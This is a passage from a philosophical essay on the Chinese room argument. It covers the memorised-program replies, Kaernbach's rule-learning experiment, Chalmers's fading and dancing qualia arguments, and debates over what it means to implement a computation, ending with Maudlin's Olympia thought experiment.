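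In the original room, Searle had to reason from a part to the whole, as Zarubin did about the students in the stadium. Once the man has memorised the program, Searle reasons from the whole to its parts, concluding that no part of the man understands Chinese because the man doesn't.

Copeland thinks the argument is no safer when the man has memorised the program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that a homunculus, or little agent, in the man's head might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. When we catch a cricket ball, he says, parts of our brains solve tensor equations, which few cricketers could solve on paper. The example shows that part of a person can do something the person can't. But solving an equation in this sense isn't the same as understanding it, so the example gives no reason to think the homunculus exists.

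### Symbols and lunch in the same head

An observer can tell fairly easily which of Vera's thoughts are idle, because the last letter on her sheet shows the state of the computation and the observer can ignore everything in her head. This is harder with the man who has memorised his program. He has no sheet, so the program's current state, the symbol he is about to change, his boredom and his plans for lunch are all in his brain.

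The operator still has both idle thoughts and task thoughts. Suppose a rule tells him to copy the symbol in slot 12 into slot 40. In the room he would have copied it from one slip of paper to another. Now he has to recall the symbol in slot 12 and remember from then on that slot 40 contains the same one. Later answers may change if he forgets this, but not if he forgets an idle thought, such as one about lunch.

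In practice, the man's private thoughts are more likely to interfere with the computation once he has memorised the program than they were in the room. A symbol on a slip of paper stays there while he daydreams, but a memorised symbol can fade or get mixed up with another. The thoughts most likely to disrupt his work are those that need the same kind of memory, as with the abacus users who could chat while calculating but could not answer mathematical questions.

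The memorised program also makes it unclear whose private thoughts are in question. If functionalism is right and the program is good enough, the man's brain contains the thoughts of a Chinese speaker as well as his own. These might include a memory of rice porridge, which would consist of many of the man's own thoughts as he copies and compares symbols. That memory would affect the answers without his knowing about it, while thoughts he is aware of, such as his plans for lunch, would not affect them.

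Searle considered the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, and replied that they are "not even remotely alike". The English subsystem, he said, knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that the Chinese subsystem is just part of the English one, because the man shuffles the symbols according to English rules. He thought the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding was that its answers would fool a Chinese speaker, and he had devised the example to show that this isn't enough.

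Searle is entitled to ask for a better reason to believe in a second mind. But his account of what the Chinese subsystem knows describes what the man knows while running it. Someone who believes in the second mind would say that it knows about hamburgers even though the man knows only about squiggles.

### Speaking Chinese from nine to five

In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block denies that memorising the program removes any part of the system. The man used to copy symbols between pieces of paper, and now he copies them between mental counterparts of those papers. He does the processor's work and also stands in for the rest of the machine. Block argues that if the man and his papers formed a system that understood Chinese, the system he now runs in his head understands it too.

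*Block's Reply*, from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, reproduces an example in which the man runs the memorised program as a job. He arrives on Monday and follows the program until five o'clock. He concentrates on the instructions and doesn't try to work out what anybody means. If someone speaks to him in English, he responds as the program requires, perhaps with a badly pronounced "No speak English" that he may not recognise as English. After five he reacts to Chinese like anyone else who doesn't speak it.

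The man occasionally glances at his watch during working hours. Block compares these glances to the noise and heat that a computer gives off, which are not part of its program. So an idle thought can show in the man's behaviour without changing any of his answers. But a glance might mislead the person he is talking to, who would naturally assume that the Chinese speaker was in a hurry.

Block concludes that two intelligent systems share one body, and that the man's ignorance of the other system's thoughts doesn't show that it has none. He points out that in real cases of multiple personality, one personality is often unaware of the others. Cole also compares the case to multiple personality, with one person who speaks only English and another who speaks only Chinese.

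Harnad objected to this comparison at a seminar in the 1990s. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, recalls him saying that psychiatrists had never recorded a second being with a totally different language and abilities in someone's head. Neal replies that they have never examined anyone who could memorise such a program either. Computers in 2006 had at least a billion times the speed and readily available memory of a person working by hand, and nobody knows what a person with those abilities would be like. Neal's reply is a good answer to Harnad, but it also weakens Block's appeal to real patients, because their personalities did not come from memorising rules.

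Haugeland replies that Searle is asking what it would be like to consciously carry out, in his own mind, the operations that are supposed to produce another mind. Searle would then be only the implementer, and the theory doesn't predict that the implementer will understand Chinese. This reply doesn't depend on the comparison with patients.

Chalmers similarly describes "two mental systems realized within the same physical space". He says the organisation that gives rise to the Chinese speaker's experiences is quite distinct from the one that gives rise to the operator's. By organisation he means a pattern of causes and effects, and the same matter can have more than one. When a modern computer imitates an old games console, for example, the same chips run both the computer's operating system and the console's game. The game would stop without the operating system, but it has different rules.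 The Chinese subsystem could likewise depend on the English speaker for every step without sharing his beliefs. Whether it would have any beliefs of its own depends on whether functionalism is true.

### Restrepo's defence of Searle

Restrepo (2012) argues against Block and Copeland in *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room. Part 1* that the man's understanding is what matters. If the right computation is enough for understanding, whoever performs it should understand, and the man performs it. Employers used to pay people to be computers, and they could hardly have refused to pay by claiming that a system of clerk, pencil and paper had done the sums. Similarly, a murderer could not escape punishment by claiming that the killer was a system made up of himself and his gun. Restrepo mainly discusses the man in the room but thinks the memorised version is an easier case, since the man no longer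 uses papers.

Restrepo also rejects the comparison with multiple personality. The man must understand English while he produces the Chinese answers, because the rules are in English, so he doesn't switch from one language to the other. If both personalities belong to him, it matters whether he understands Chinese through either of them. If they are two people, Restrepo argues, the second person carries out the program, and the man is no longer an example of somebody who runs it without understanding.

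That last step misdescribes Block's view. In Block's example the man follows the rules, and the Chinese speaker exists because he follows them. We don't normally think a person operates her own neurons one at a time, even though she wouldn't exist without their activity. Restrepo may be right that the man is the computer, but it doesn't follow that any understanding the computation produces is his.

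Restrepo admits that the example of a child who secretly uses a calculator in a multiplication test is troubling. The child can get full marks without understanding multiplication. On his view the answers are the child's own work, so he suggests that one could say the child does understand, though not in the lasting way the test was meant to measure.

After defending Searle's reasoning, Restrepo (2012) rejects his conclusion in *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room. Part 2*, arguing that the man does understand Chinese. To make the case easier to judge, he swaps the languages, so that a man who speaks only Chinese runs a program for English. The man would interpret ambiguous words as English speakers do. If someone suggests going sailing at the bank, he might reply that the water is too cold, but he won't warn them about the bank's guards. His response times would also match those of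 English speakers, who in experiments recognise BIRD as a word more quickly after seeing ROBIN than after XXXX, an effect called semantic priming. Restrepo thinks the best explanation of these similarities is that the man understands English.

*Demolishing Searle's Chinese Room* reaches a similar position more directly. It argues that anyone who has memorised the program speaks Chinese, so Searle needs an independent reason to deny that they understand it. Searle's reason is that the man has no idea what the words refer to, though the paper claims Searle gives none.

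Restrepo's argument from response times assumes that the man must answer as fast as a native speaker, but Searle requires only that his answers be as good. Restrepo calculates that a man performing 10¹⁶ operations per second, and moving one centimetre for each, would have to travel at 100 billion kilometres per second, far faster than light. Real response times from people who have memorised rules without knowing what they mean are therefore more useful, and Christian Kaernbach had collected some for an experiment he published in 2005.

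### Kaernbach's letters

Kaernbach wanted to test the virtual mind reply on real people. He taught them the rules of a finite field, which is a limited set of numbers that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided (except by zero) without producing a number outside the set. The problems, rules and answers all used letters in place of the numbers. The participants worked from a table at first and eventually knew the rules by heart, so they went through both versions of Searle's example.

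A field with five numbers is enough to show what such a task is like. The numbers are 0 to 4, and adding them is like counting round a clock with five hours, so 3 + 4 makes 2. If K stands for 0, T for 1, B for 2, R for 3 and M for 4, the rules for addition are:

| First letter | then B | then K | then M | then R | then T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | M | B | T | K | R |
| K | B | K | M | R | T |
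| M | T | M | R | B | K |
| R | K | R | B | T | M |
| T | R | T | K | M | B |

Suppose the problem is R followed by M. Someone who has only learned the table remembers that the answer is B. Someone who knows the code can get the same answer by working out that 3 + 4 is 7, which is 2 more than 5, and that 2 stands for B.

Even a learner who guessed that the letters were numbers couldn't fully decode this table. K must be 0, because it leaves every other letter unchanged. But the table works just as well if T is 2, B is 4, R is 1 and M is 3, and two other codes also work. This supports Searle's point that rules for symbols don't determine what the symbols mean. Adding a multiplication table, though, would leave only one of the four codes, because 1 is the only number that leaves every other number unchanged when multiplied by it. More rules can therefore narrow down the possible meanings, but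 the learner couldn't tell from either table that the letters were numbers.

As Searle would have expected, Kaernbach's uninformed participants mastered the rules but did not report knowing what the letters meant. They might still have had tacit knowledge, which they used but could not report. To test this, Kaernbach compared their reaction times with those of a control group who knew what the task was about. If both groups were slower on the same problems, something in the uninformed participants might have been treating the letters as numbers.

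The two patterns were quite similar, but Kaernbach attributed the similarity to memory load (how much the participants had to keep in mind) and to response priming, in which something a person has just seen or done makes a particular response quicker. In the table above, for example, people might answer K followed by R quickly because the answer, R, is already in front of them. Neither effect requires knowing that K is zero. Kaernbach found no trace of tacit knowledge in the uninformed group and took this as evidence against the virtual mind reply.

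His results are awkward for Restrepo, since people who understood a task and people who didn't had similar reaction times. The results are much weaker evidence against the virtual mind reply. Its defenders think a program capable of real conversation might create a mind, but they have no reason to expect a short table of letters to create one, so they would have predicted the same result as Searle.

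Explaining the reaction times without mentioning meaning doesn't rule out understanding either. Memory load and response priming can explain why the two patterns were similar only if they also affected the control group, who did know what the letters meant. A computational functionalist also expects formal processes to explain how quickly a native Chinese speaker answers a question, but doesn't conclude that the speaker understands nothing.

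### From a table to a conversation

A person who has memorised the table of 25 sums never meets a new one, because the field has no others. Choi's argument that a finite rulebook must contain general methods applies only to subjects with no limit on the number of possible questions, such as ordinary arithmetic and conversation.

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque proposes a "Summation Room", where a person who can't add receives twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their total. One possible book lists the answer to every problem. Levesque agrees that somebody who memorised it would not be adding, but it would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it couldn't exist. A second, pamphlet-sized book has a table for adding pairs of single digits and instructions for combining the results.

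To add 7 to 158, for instance, the person looks up 7 and 8 and finds 15. He keeps the 5 and looks up the 1 with the next digit, 5, which gives 06. He keeps the 6 and looks up the 0 with the remaining 1, which gives 01. He keeps the 1, so the answer is 165. Levesque claims that someone who memorises this book really knows how to add, even if he has never heard of addition and doesn't realise that the marks are numbers. Similarly, Bob may speak French without knowing that it is Alice's first language.

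Levesque thinks the same must hold for Chinese. If nobody could produce such totals without adding, it is even less likely that anybody could hold an unrestricted conversation without knowing the language. Searle would therefore be wrong to say that the man still wouldn't understand Chinese after memorising a book that works.

Levesque explicitly treats knowing how to speak a language and understanding what is said as interchangeable for his purposes, but Searle's case depends on the difference between them. We can reasonably say that a person is adding if he follows the right procedure, even if he doesn't know that the marks are numbers. But Searle described a man who follows the right procedure for Chinese without knowing that the marks are about hamburgers, and Searle denies that this man understands the marks.

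Levesque's pamphlet could support a harder version of Kaernbach's experiment. People could learn the procedure in letters and then answer problems they had never seen, which would require a method, not just a memorised list. A program that could converse is far beyond anyone's memory. Even if someone learned one, testing them for tacit knowledge would not settle the dispute with Block and Cole, who expect the operator to know no Chinese.

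## One worker updating slips of paper in place of neurons

Neither the man in the Chinese room nor the man who has memorised the program can tell us whether running it produces understanding. A functionalist needs some other reason to think it does, and Chalmers offers one in *The Conscious Mind*. He starts with a person who certainly understands Chinese and changes her in small steps until only a worker and billions of slips of paper are left. He argues that her experience would survive every step, and that the worker's own consciousness would have nothing to do with that experience.

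### Computations with parts

The argument relies on an exact account of what it means to implement a computation. Chalmers describes a computation as a set of components, each with a limited number of possible values. Given the current values and the input, rules determine each component's next value and the output.

To implement the computation, a physical system needs a separate region for each component, and a mapping from that region's states to the component's values. It must also follow every rule reliably, including those that a particular run never uses. If a rule leads from the values [S₁, …, Sₙ] and an input I to the values [S′₁, …, S′ₙ] and an output O, then being in a state that maps to the old values and receiving an input that maps to I must reliably cause the system to enter a state that maps to the new values and produce an output that maps to O.

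Vera's parity checker has only one component, which is either even or odd. The last letter on her sheet is the region that holds it. Anything she would read as an E maps to even, and anything she would read as an O maps to odd. Four statements then have to be true of her, one for each line of her table, and none of them concerns her thoughts about soup. For example, an O on the sheet followed by a 0 in the row must reliably cause her to write another O. The criterion requires this even though the row 1101 never puts her in that position.

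A network of three neurons shows why the regions have to be separate. At each step, A fires if C has just fired, B fires if A has just fired, and C fires if exactly one of A and B has just fired. With 1 for firing and 0 for not firing, the network goes through seven patterns and starts again:

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
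| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A worker can run this network with three slips of paper. She could produce the same table with one slip by repeatedly counting from 1 to 7 and looking up each number in a printed list of patterns. But then nothing on her desk would stand for A, and A's firing would have no effect on B. The rule about separate regions excludes this shortcut.

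A system with more components is much less likely to meet the criterion by accident. Something with two states and two possible inputs can have 2⁴, or 16, different tables, one of which is the parity checker's. The three-neuron network has eight patterns, each of which could be followed by any of the eight, so its table is one of 8⁸, or about 17 million. For 1,000 components with ten values each, Chalmers puts the chance at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

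### From a brain to one worker

Chalmers's series begins with a Chinese speaker looking at a red apple. He replaces one of her neurons with a tiny worker he calls a demon. The demon receives the signals that the neuron would have received, works out what it would have done, and stimulates the neighbouring neurons accordingly. Other demons replace other neurons, one at a time, until her skull contains billions of them signalling to one another. If the demons wouldn't fit, they could work outside the skull and communicate by radio.

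Chalmers then has one demon take over the jobs of two neighbouring demons, keeping a slip of paper in each place to record the state of the neuron that used to be there. This merging continues until a single demon runs around the skull updating billions of slips, each according to what is written on the neighbouring slips. This is the Chinese room with a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a brain as its program.

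The last worker has a problem that the separate demons did not. Suppose she runs the three-neuron network starting from 1, 0, 0. If she changes A to 0 before she works out B, she will leave B at 0 when it should become 1. To avoid this, she can write the new values on a second set of slips or keep the old ones in her head for a moment.

At one slip a second, the worker would take about 2,700 years to update 86 billion neurons once. If the simulation needed a thousand updates for each second of the speaker's life, one second of looking at the apple would take 2.7 million years. To keep up with a real brain, the worker would have to update 86 trillion slips a second.

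### Fading and dancing qualia

If the worker and her slips produce no experience, the Chinese speaker's experience must have disappeared somewhere in the series, either suddenly or gradually.

If consciousness disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron would destroy a whole field of rich experience. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump. He could also replace the neuron bit by bit, and then replacing a few molecules would have to destroy the experience.

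If experience disappeared gradually, somebody in the middle of the series would have faded experiences. Chalmers calls this person Joe in his first version of the story, which uses silicon chips instead of demons. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims at the players' bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only a tepid pink. He complains about the noise and his throbbing headache, though he hears only a distant rumble and feels only a slight twinge. His functional organisation, the pattern of causes and effects among the parts of his brain, hasn't changed, so he makes the same judgements as before. He is rational and conscious, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that experience would not fade.

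Chalmers accepts that experience could change by degrees, but he rejects the intermediate cases because Joe's mistakes would be so large. His argument may look like the old puzzle in which somebody removes a heap of sand one grain at a time and can never say when it stops being a heap, but it doesn't assume that one more replacement can never matter.

The fading argument leaves open whether the slips might produce a different experience, such as blue where the original speaker saw red. To rule this out, Chalmers points out that ten unnoticeable changes cannot turn red into blue, so somewhere in the series two systems must have noticeably different experiences even though they differ in no more than a tenth of the brain. He imagines installing the replacement for that tenth beside the original circuit, with a switch between them. Each time somebody flips the switch, the speaker's experience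 of the apple switches between red and blue. But her organisation is the same whichever circuit is connected, so she doesn't react or come to believe that anything has happened, even if she is staring at the apple. Chalmers calls these dancing qualia and finds them much harder to accept than the case of Joe. The spare circuit could consist of demons, or of one demon with slips of paper.

The slow worker doesn't fit easily into this experiment. At one slip a second, she would need about 270 years to update a tenth of the brain once, while the other nine-tenths would have to wait. Chalmers admits that the switch doesn't rule out that a change of speed alone alters experience, though he thinks it would be odd if speed mattered and nothing else did. He can accommodate her in the fading argument by slowing the whole system down as one more stage in the series.

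He admits another gap. In experiments by Rensink, O'Regan and Clark, people missed quite large changes to a picture when they weren't attending to the part that changed. So the colours at the edge of someone's vision might switch without her noticing. But a view that relied on this would have to hold that what the brain is made of affects only the experiences she isn't attending to. On that view, if the apple were at the edge of her vision, it might appear blue to her until she looked at it.

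The series also raises a problem for rules against minds within minds, such as Putnam's. Silicon chips have no minds and demons do, so under a strict rule the Chinese speaker would keep her experience if chips replaced her neurons but lose it if demons did the same work. Chalmers thinks such a rule would be as arbitrary as an exception for gold in Newton's laws.

### What the slips do and what the worker does

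Chalmers concludes that the causal pattern among the slips is responsible for the experience, and that the worker is only "a kind of causal facilitator". One slip affects the worker, who changes the next slip, much as one neuron affects another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Margaret Boden makes the related point that the brain is the causal basis of intelligence but the person is what has it, so it is a mistake to ask whether the operator understands.

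One good reason to locate the pattern among the slips is that the work would go on as before if someone else took over between two updates, but not if somebody shuffled the slips. But the slips don't change one another on their own, so the work stops if the worker goes home and nobody replaces her.

Every causal influence also passes through the same worker, whereas a brain has separate connections between its neurons. This doesn't matter to Chalmers, because he defines functional organisation by how each component's state depends on the states of the others, regardless of how the influence travels between them. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on the connections could accept the billions of demons but object to merging them. Chalmers could reply that each merger is a small change, so the objector must again choose between a sudden loss of experience and somebody like Joe.

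His remark that a look-up table could do the worker's job needs a small addition. A table is only a list, so it needs a device that reads the slips, finds the right line and writes the result. With that added, the remark provides a test for the five things in an operator's mind. Take away the worker, install the device, and ask what it must have in place of each of them if the slips are to change as before:

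| In the worker's mind | What the device needs instead |
|---|---|
| idle thoughts | nothing |
| task thoughts | a way to tell marks apart, find the line and write; also a store for any values she kept in her head |
| the intention to go on | a motor or something else that keeps it running |
| dispositions | a correct line for every case, including those that never come up |
| knowing what the marks mean | nothing, if the rules mention only their shapes |

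A device replacing the worker would need some substitute for her attention, her persistence and her readiness for unusual cases, but not for her boredom or any idea she has that the slips stand for neurons. The device could supply what is needed without being conscious. This supports Chalmers's claim that her consciousness is irrelevant to how the system works, but it doesn't mean that her mind contributed nothing to the computation.

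The test also doesn't show that the worker contributed nothing to the Chinese speaker's mind. Chalmers allows the chip that replaces a neuron to use a look-up table too, as long as it gives the right output for each input. If anything that a table could replace contributed nothing, then neurons would contribute nothing either.

The table must also leave the slips in place. For a hundred neurons that either fire or don't, each with ten neighbours, the device needs at most 100 short tables of 1,024 lines. A single table covering every pattern of the hundred neurons would have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ lines and no separate parts. Chalmers accepts that a giant table that merely stores an output for every pattern of inputs, like one Block described in 1981, is probably not conscious. He sees no obvious way to turn a brain into such a table by small steps, so the fading argument doesn't apply to it.

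The same requirement applies to the operator who memorises everything. Chalmers gives him a "supermemory module" with billions of locations, so that each slip still has its own place.

### Searle's review

In *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, a review of Chalmers's book, Searle (1997) wrote that the fading and dancing arguments assume what they are supposed to prove. He asked readers to imagine a robot that behaves as if it were conscious but has no brain-like structure that could cause consciousness. He said that Chalmers's argument does not show that such a robot is impossible.

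Searle also mentioned patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause complete paralysis. Some are fully conscious although their doctors think they are brain-dead. Searle took this as proof that people with the same functional organisation can differ in consciousness. He and Chalmers argued about it in an exchange of letters, *'Consciousness and the Philosophers'* (Chalmers and Searle, 1997), in which Searle maintained that the patients have the same organisation as unconscious people because they behave in the same way. Chalmers replied on his website that a great deal goes on in the head of a conscious, paralysed person that doesn't go on in an unconscious one. He is clearly right, because functional organisation includes what happens inside a person, and Searle's example concerns only behaviour.

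Searle's remarks about the word "notice" are harder to answer. Chalmers relies on the claim that someone whose experience changed completely would notice. In their exchange, Searle objects that "notice" here refers only to the outward signs of noticing and the organisation behind them. Someone might consciously notice the change and be unable to say so.

Searle had described such a case in a 1992 passage, which Chalmers quotes. As chips replace your brain, you realise you are going blind. You want to cry out, but you hear your own voice say that you see a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could support this new belief. The remaining neurons behave just as they did when they helped to support ordinary beliefs, and Searle doesn't think the chips have beliefs. Someone who had been thinking "Nice basketball game" would now be terrified, and nothing in the pattern of her brain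 activity would explain the difference.

This is a good answer to Searle's story, because something must cause the patient's terror. It doesn't work against an opponent who accepts that Joe is possible and says he wrongly believes all is well. Against that opponent, Chalmers can appeal only to the fact that rational people are usually right about their own experiences. But he also points out that when experience fades in ordinary life, as when someone falls asleep, the brain's functioning changes too. Nobody has observed experience changing while functional organisation stayed the same, so ordinary cases provide little evidence about whether people in Joe's position would be right.

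Chalmers suggests that somebody could, in principle, have the switch installed and report what happened. He expects the person to say that the apple stayed red, and he thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. But the experiment guarantees that report, since both circuits produce the same words. As with the man in the Chinese room, both sides predict the same testimony, so it can't decide between them. Chalmers calls his thought experiments plausibility arguments and concedes that an opponent could accept fading qualia without contradiction. They show how much someone has to accept to deny that the slips produce experience, though some people will accept it.

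### Causes that pass through a decision

The worker can stop whenever she likes, whereas a neuron doesn't decide whether to fire. Hayes emphasized this difference when he denied that a man who chooses to obey instructions is running a program. Similarly, if a change to one slip leads to a change in the next only because the worker freely decides to make it, perhaps the slips don't act on one another as neurons do.

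Two of Searle's own examples count against this view, though he might be expected to hold it. To explain why thermostats have no physical structure in common, he lists several kinds in his review, including a person who watches a thermometer and turns the furnace on and off. He counts this as a thermostat even though the link between temperature and furnace is a person's decision.

The other example is Haugeland's demon in the skull. A woman's neurons can no longer release the chemicals that carry signals between them. Whenever a neuron would have released some, a tiny and extremely fast demon tickles the next neuron so that it reacts as usual. Haugeland asked whether she still thinks. Searle answered that her neurons still have the right causal powers and "just need some help from the demon". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who quotes this answer in a commentary printed with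 Searle's original article, regards it as accepting the systems reply, because Searle listens to the woman and ignores the demon. Hofstadter goes too far, since Searle can still insist that there must be neurons for the demon to help. But Searle can't also hold that a chain of causes stops being good enough for a mind once it passes through an agent.

Chalmers's criterion, which requires that the marks on the neighbouring slips reliably cause the right new mark, leads to a similar conclusion. A decision can be a reliable link between the two, just as a red light causes drivers to stop although each of them decides to brake. If the worker's freedom means that she might write something else in exactly the same circumstances, she doesn't meet the criterion, but neither does a machine with a loose wire. If it means only that she would stop for a good reason, such as a fire, then the work depends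 on her willingness as a computer depends on its electricity supply.

### What each claim needs

The claim that the worker's consciousness is irrelevant to the computation requires much less than the claim that the slips produce experience:

| Premise | Needed for her irrelevance to the computation | Needed for experience among the slips |
|---|---|---|
| To implement a computation is to match its rules in causes and effects | yes | yes |
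| The worker follows all the rules reliably | yes | yes |
| A finite number of parts and values captures everything in the brain's organisation that matters to experience | no | yes |
| Experience can't vanish at a single small step | no | yes |
| A rational, attentive being can't be wrong about most of its own experience | no | yes |

Searle can therefore agree that the worker's boredom doesn't change any slip and still deny that the slips understand Chinese. Hayes would reject the first premise, and so might someone who thinks computation requires meaning.

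Chalmers also makes an intermediate claim, that the worker's consciousness is irrelevant to whatever experience the slips produce. This doesn't follow from its being irrelevant to the computation. If experience depended partly on what a system's parts were made of, or on whether they were conscious, a worker and a mechanical device could update the slips in exactly the same way and only one of the two systems might have any experience. To rule this out, Chalmers has to apply the fading and dancing qualia arguments again, this time to the step where the device replaces the worker.

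Even if Chalmers is right, his argument directly covers only a program that copies a conscious brain neuron by neuron. He calls this "the thin end of the wedge". If one program can produce a mind when a person runs it by hand, Searle is wrong that no program could, but Chalmers leaves open how many others would. The same worker might use the same slips to run Schank's restaurant program, and the argument would give no reason to think that anything in the room understood what a hamburger was.

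## The operator who secretly plans to break the rules

Chalmers's criterion for implementing a computation covers even the rules that a particular run never uses. An operator's secret plan to break one of those rules could therefore affect whether they implement the computation, even if the plan changes nothing they write.

### Karl and the two 0s

Suppose Karl, still angry with his brother, is checking the parity of a row he hasn't seen in advance. He has secretly resolved to tear up the sheet if two 0s come in a row. The row turns out to be 1101, so he writes O, E, E, O and hands it in. Vera, who has no such plan, produces the same sheet. On 1001 they would have differed:

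| Row | Vera | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| 1101 | O, E, E, O | O, E, E, O |
| 1001 | O, O, O, E | O, O, then a torn sheet |

Of the 16 possible rows of four digits, eight contain two 0s together, so Karl had an even chance of getting a row without them. With a random row of 20 digits, his chance would have been less than 2%.

Karl's behaviour fits a table like Vera's, but with five states instead of two, because his response to a 0 depends on whether the previous digit was also a 0:

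| State now | If he reads 0 | If he reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| even | writes E; now even after a 0 | writes O; now odd |
| odd | writes O; now odd after a 0 | writes E; now even |
| even after a 0 | tears up the sheet | writes O; now odd |
| odd after a 0 | tears up the sheet | writes E; now even |
| sheet torn | does nothing | does nothing |

If carrying out a computation means being disposed to do everything in its table, then because of his plan, Karl is carrying out a different computation that agrees with the parity checker on 1101. Nobody could discover this from the sheet. Saul Kripke based a puzzle about meaning on a similar fact, that past answers fit more than one rule.

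### Why the unused lines count

Most accounts of implementation judge Karl by what he would have done with a row he never received. This may seem unfair, but without such a requirement almost anything would compute anything, as Putnam argued in 1988. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) sets out the argument and replies to it.

Putnam considers an object such as a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from natural clocks reach it all the time, so its complete physical state is never the same twice. We can call its physical state in the first minute s₁, in the second s₂, and so on up to s₇. If A stands for s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and B for s₂, s₄ or s₆, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, like a machine that alternates between states A and B. Because the rock's physical states never repeat, we can label them to fit any other sequence too. Labelling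 s₁ and s₄ "O", and s₂ and s₃ "E", gives Vera's four letters.

Chalmers replies that the rock reproduces only a trace, the sequence of states from one run. The rock might have done something else in slightly different surroundings, and nothing in it corresponds to any machine states that the run never reaches.

Chalmers then shows that Putnam could partly repair the argument. If the rock has a clock that runs through a fixed sequence whatever happens, and a dial that stays wherever somebody sets it, any states the run missed can be matched with what the clock would do under another setting of the dial. The rock then has the right unused responses for every machine that takes no input. Chalmers accepts this result but thinks such machines are too simple to describe a mind, because each state has only one possible successor. He remarks that a wind-up toy or a videotape of his life might go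 through the same states as he does, but would not be a cognitive system.

Vera's table does take input, so "even" can lead to either "even" or "odd". Taking input is a stricter requirement, but it still isn't enough. Chalmers compares a machine that always answers 0 with one that works out whether a number is prime and then answers 0 either way. If the first machine has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, somebody can match each possible record with the state that the second machine would have reached. The first machine then counts as testing for primes, which Chalmers's rule about separate regions is meant to prevent.

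### Deleting what the run doesn't need

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues that unused responses can't make a difference to experience. A machine that takes input has many possible paths only until somebody fixes the input. Then one path is left, and a rock or a counter can match it.

Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, illustrates this with Turing's three-position wheel. Suppose the brake is on for the first tick and off afterwards. A counter like a car's milometer can then represent the wheel's positions, with 000000 and 000001 standing for the first, 000002 for the second, 000003 for the third, and so on.

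Bishop's main argument uses Chalmers's fading qualia argument against him. Imagine a robot whose program, according to functionalists, gives it an experience of the red square in front of its camera. An engineer deletes a branch that the program could have taken but doesn't, and repeats this until only one fixed sequence of steps remains. The robot goes through the same states as before and still reports a red square. If its experience has faded, it must be because she deleted instructions that the robot was never going to use. Bishop finds that implausible and concludes that the experience remains. But a rock can match a fixed sequence, so the rock would have the experience too. Bishop thinks we must therefore either accept panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present throughout matter, or deny that running a program can produce experience, and he chooses the second.

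The same deletions would make Vera behave like the man who doodles O, E, E, O on every sheet. At the first digit of 1101, her instruction is to write O for a 1 and E for a 0. If this is replaced with "write O", and the instructions for the other three digits are changed in the same way, she will write O, E, E, O whatever the row contains. On a strict view, she stopped checking parity at the first change, even though she could still respond correctly to the last three digits. If none of the changes matters, the doodler is checking parity too.

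Conscious Entities, a blog about the philosophy of mind, criticised a later version of the argument, in which the robot keeps its conditional steps and loses only the code that would have followed the unused branches. Such a robot may well keep its experience, but each of its steps still depends on a condition, and it is much less plausible that rocks contain such steps by chance. Bishop's argument works only if the deletions don't affect the robot's experience and the remaining steps are common enough to occur in a rock.

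Chalmers objected that the final robot, unlike the original, is insensitive to its input. Bishop answered by describing a robot in which the connection between the camera and the image store is broken, so the store always contains a red square. The robot will report red whatever is in front of it, but its program and data are the same as when it really saw red, so its experience should be the same. This example is not enough for Bishop's argument, because the program still has all its branches and would respond if the contents of the store changed. Chalmers had made a similar point about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, whose brains would still respond in the usual ways if something stimulated the visual cortex.

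### Olympia

The philosopher Tim Maudlin published a more careful argument in 1989. Klein (2019) points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that it doesn't depend on rocks computing anything. Maudlin assumes that rocks are ruled out by the requirement that a computer have responses it never uses, and in his argument that requirement causes the problem.

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that three claims can't all be true:

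1. Running the right program on the right input is enough for an experience such as a toothache.
2. Nothing has an experience unless it is carrying out a computation that isn't trivial.
3. Two systems with exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experience, if any, during that period.

Maudlin begins with Klara, a clockwork computer that runs a program for a toothache. Its memory is a row of water troughs, each storing a 1 or a 0 by being full or empty. He rearranges the troughs so that on this run Klara visits them from left to right. If it has to return to one, he puts another trough at the later place and joins the two with a pipe, so that filling or emptying one does the same to the other.

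Next he builds a simpler machine, Olympia, named after the automaton in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*. At this stage it is only a mechanical arm that moves along the row, filling and emptying troughs exactly as Klara did. The arm would do the same whatever the troughs contained, so it isn't processing any information. Someone who thinks experience requires a serious computation must say that the arm has no toothache.

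To supply the missing responses, Maudlin adds a float at every trough and connects each float by a chain to its own copy of Klara. A block of wood in each copy's gears holds it at the step the arm will have reached at that trough. If the water is at the wrong level when the arm arrives, the float moves and pulls out the block. That copy of Klara then takes over, and the arm stops. Whatever the troughs contain, Olympia now does what Klara would have done, so she is running the program and, if running it is enough for a toothache, has a toothache.

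But on the original run the water is always at the expected level, so no float rises or falls, the chains hang slack and the copies never move. The arm does exactly what it did before Maudlin added the copies. If experience depends only on physical activity, adding them can't have given Olympia a toothache.

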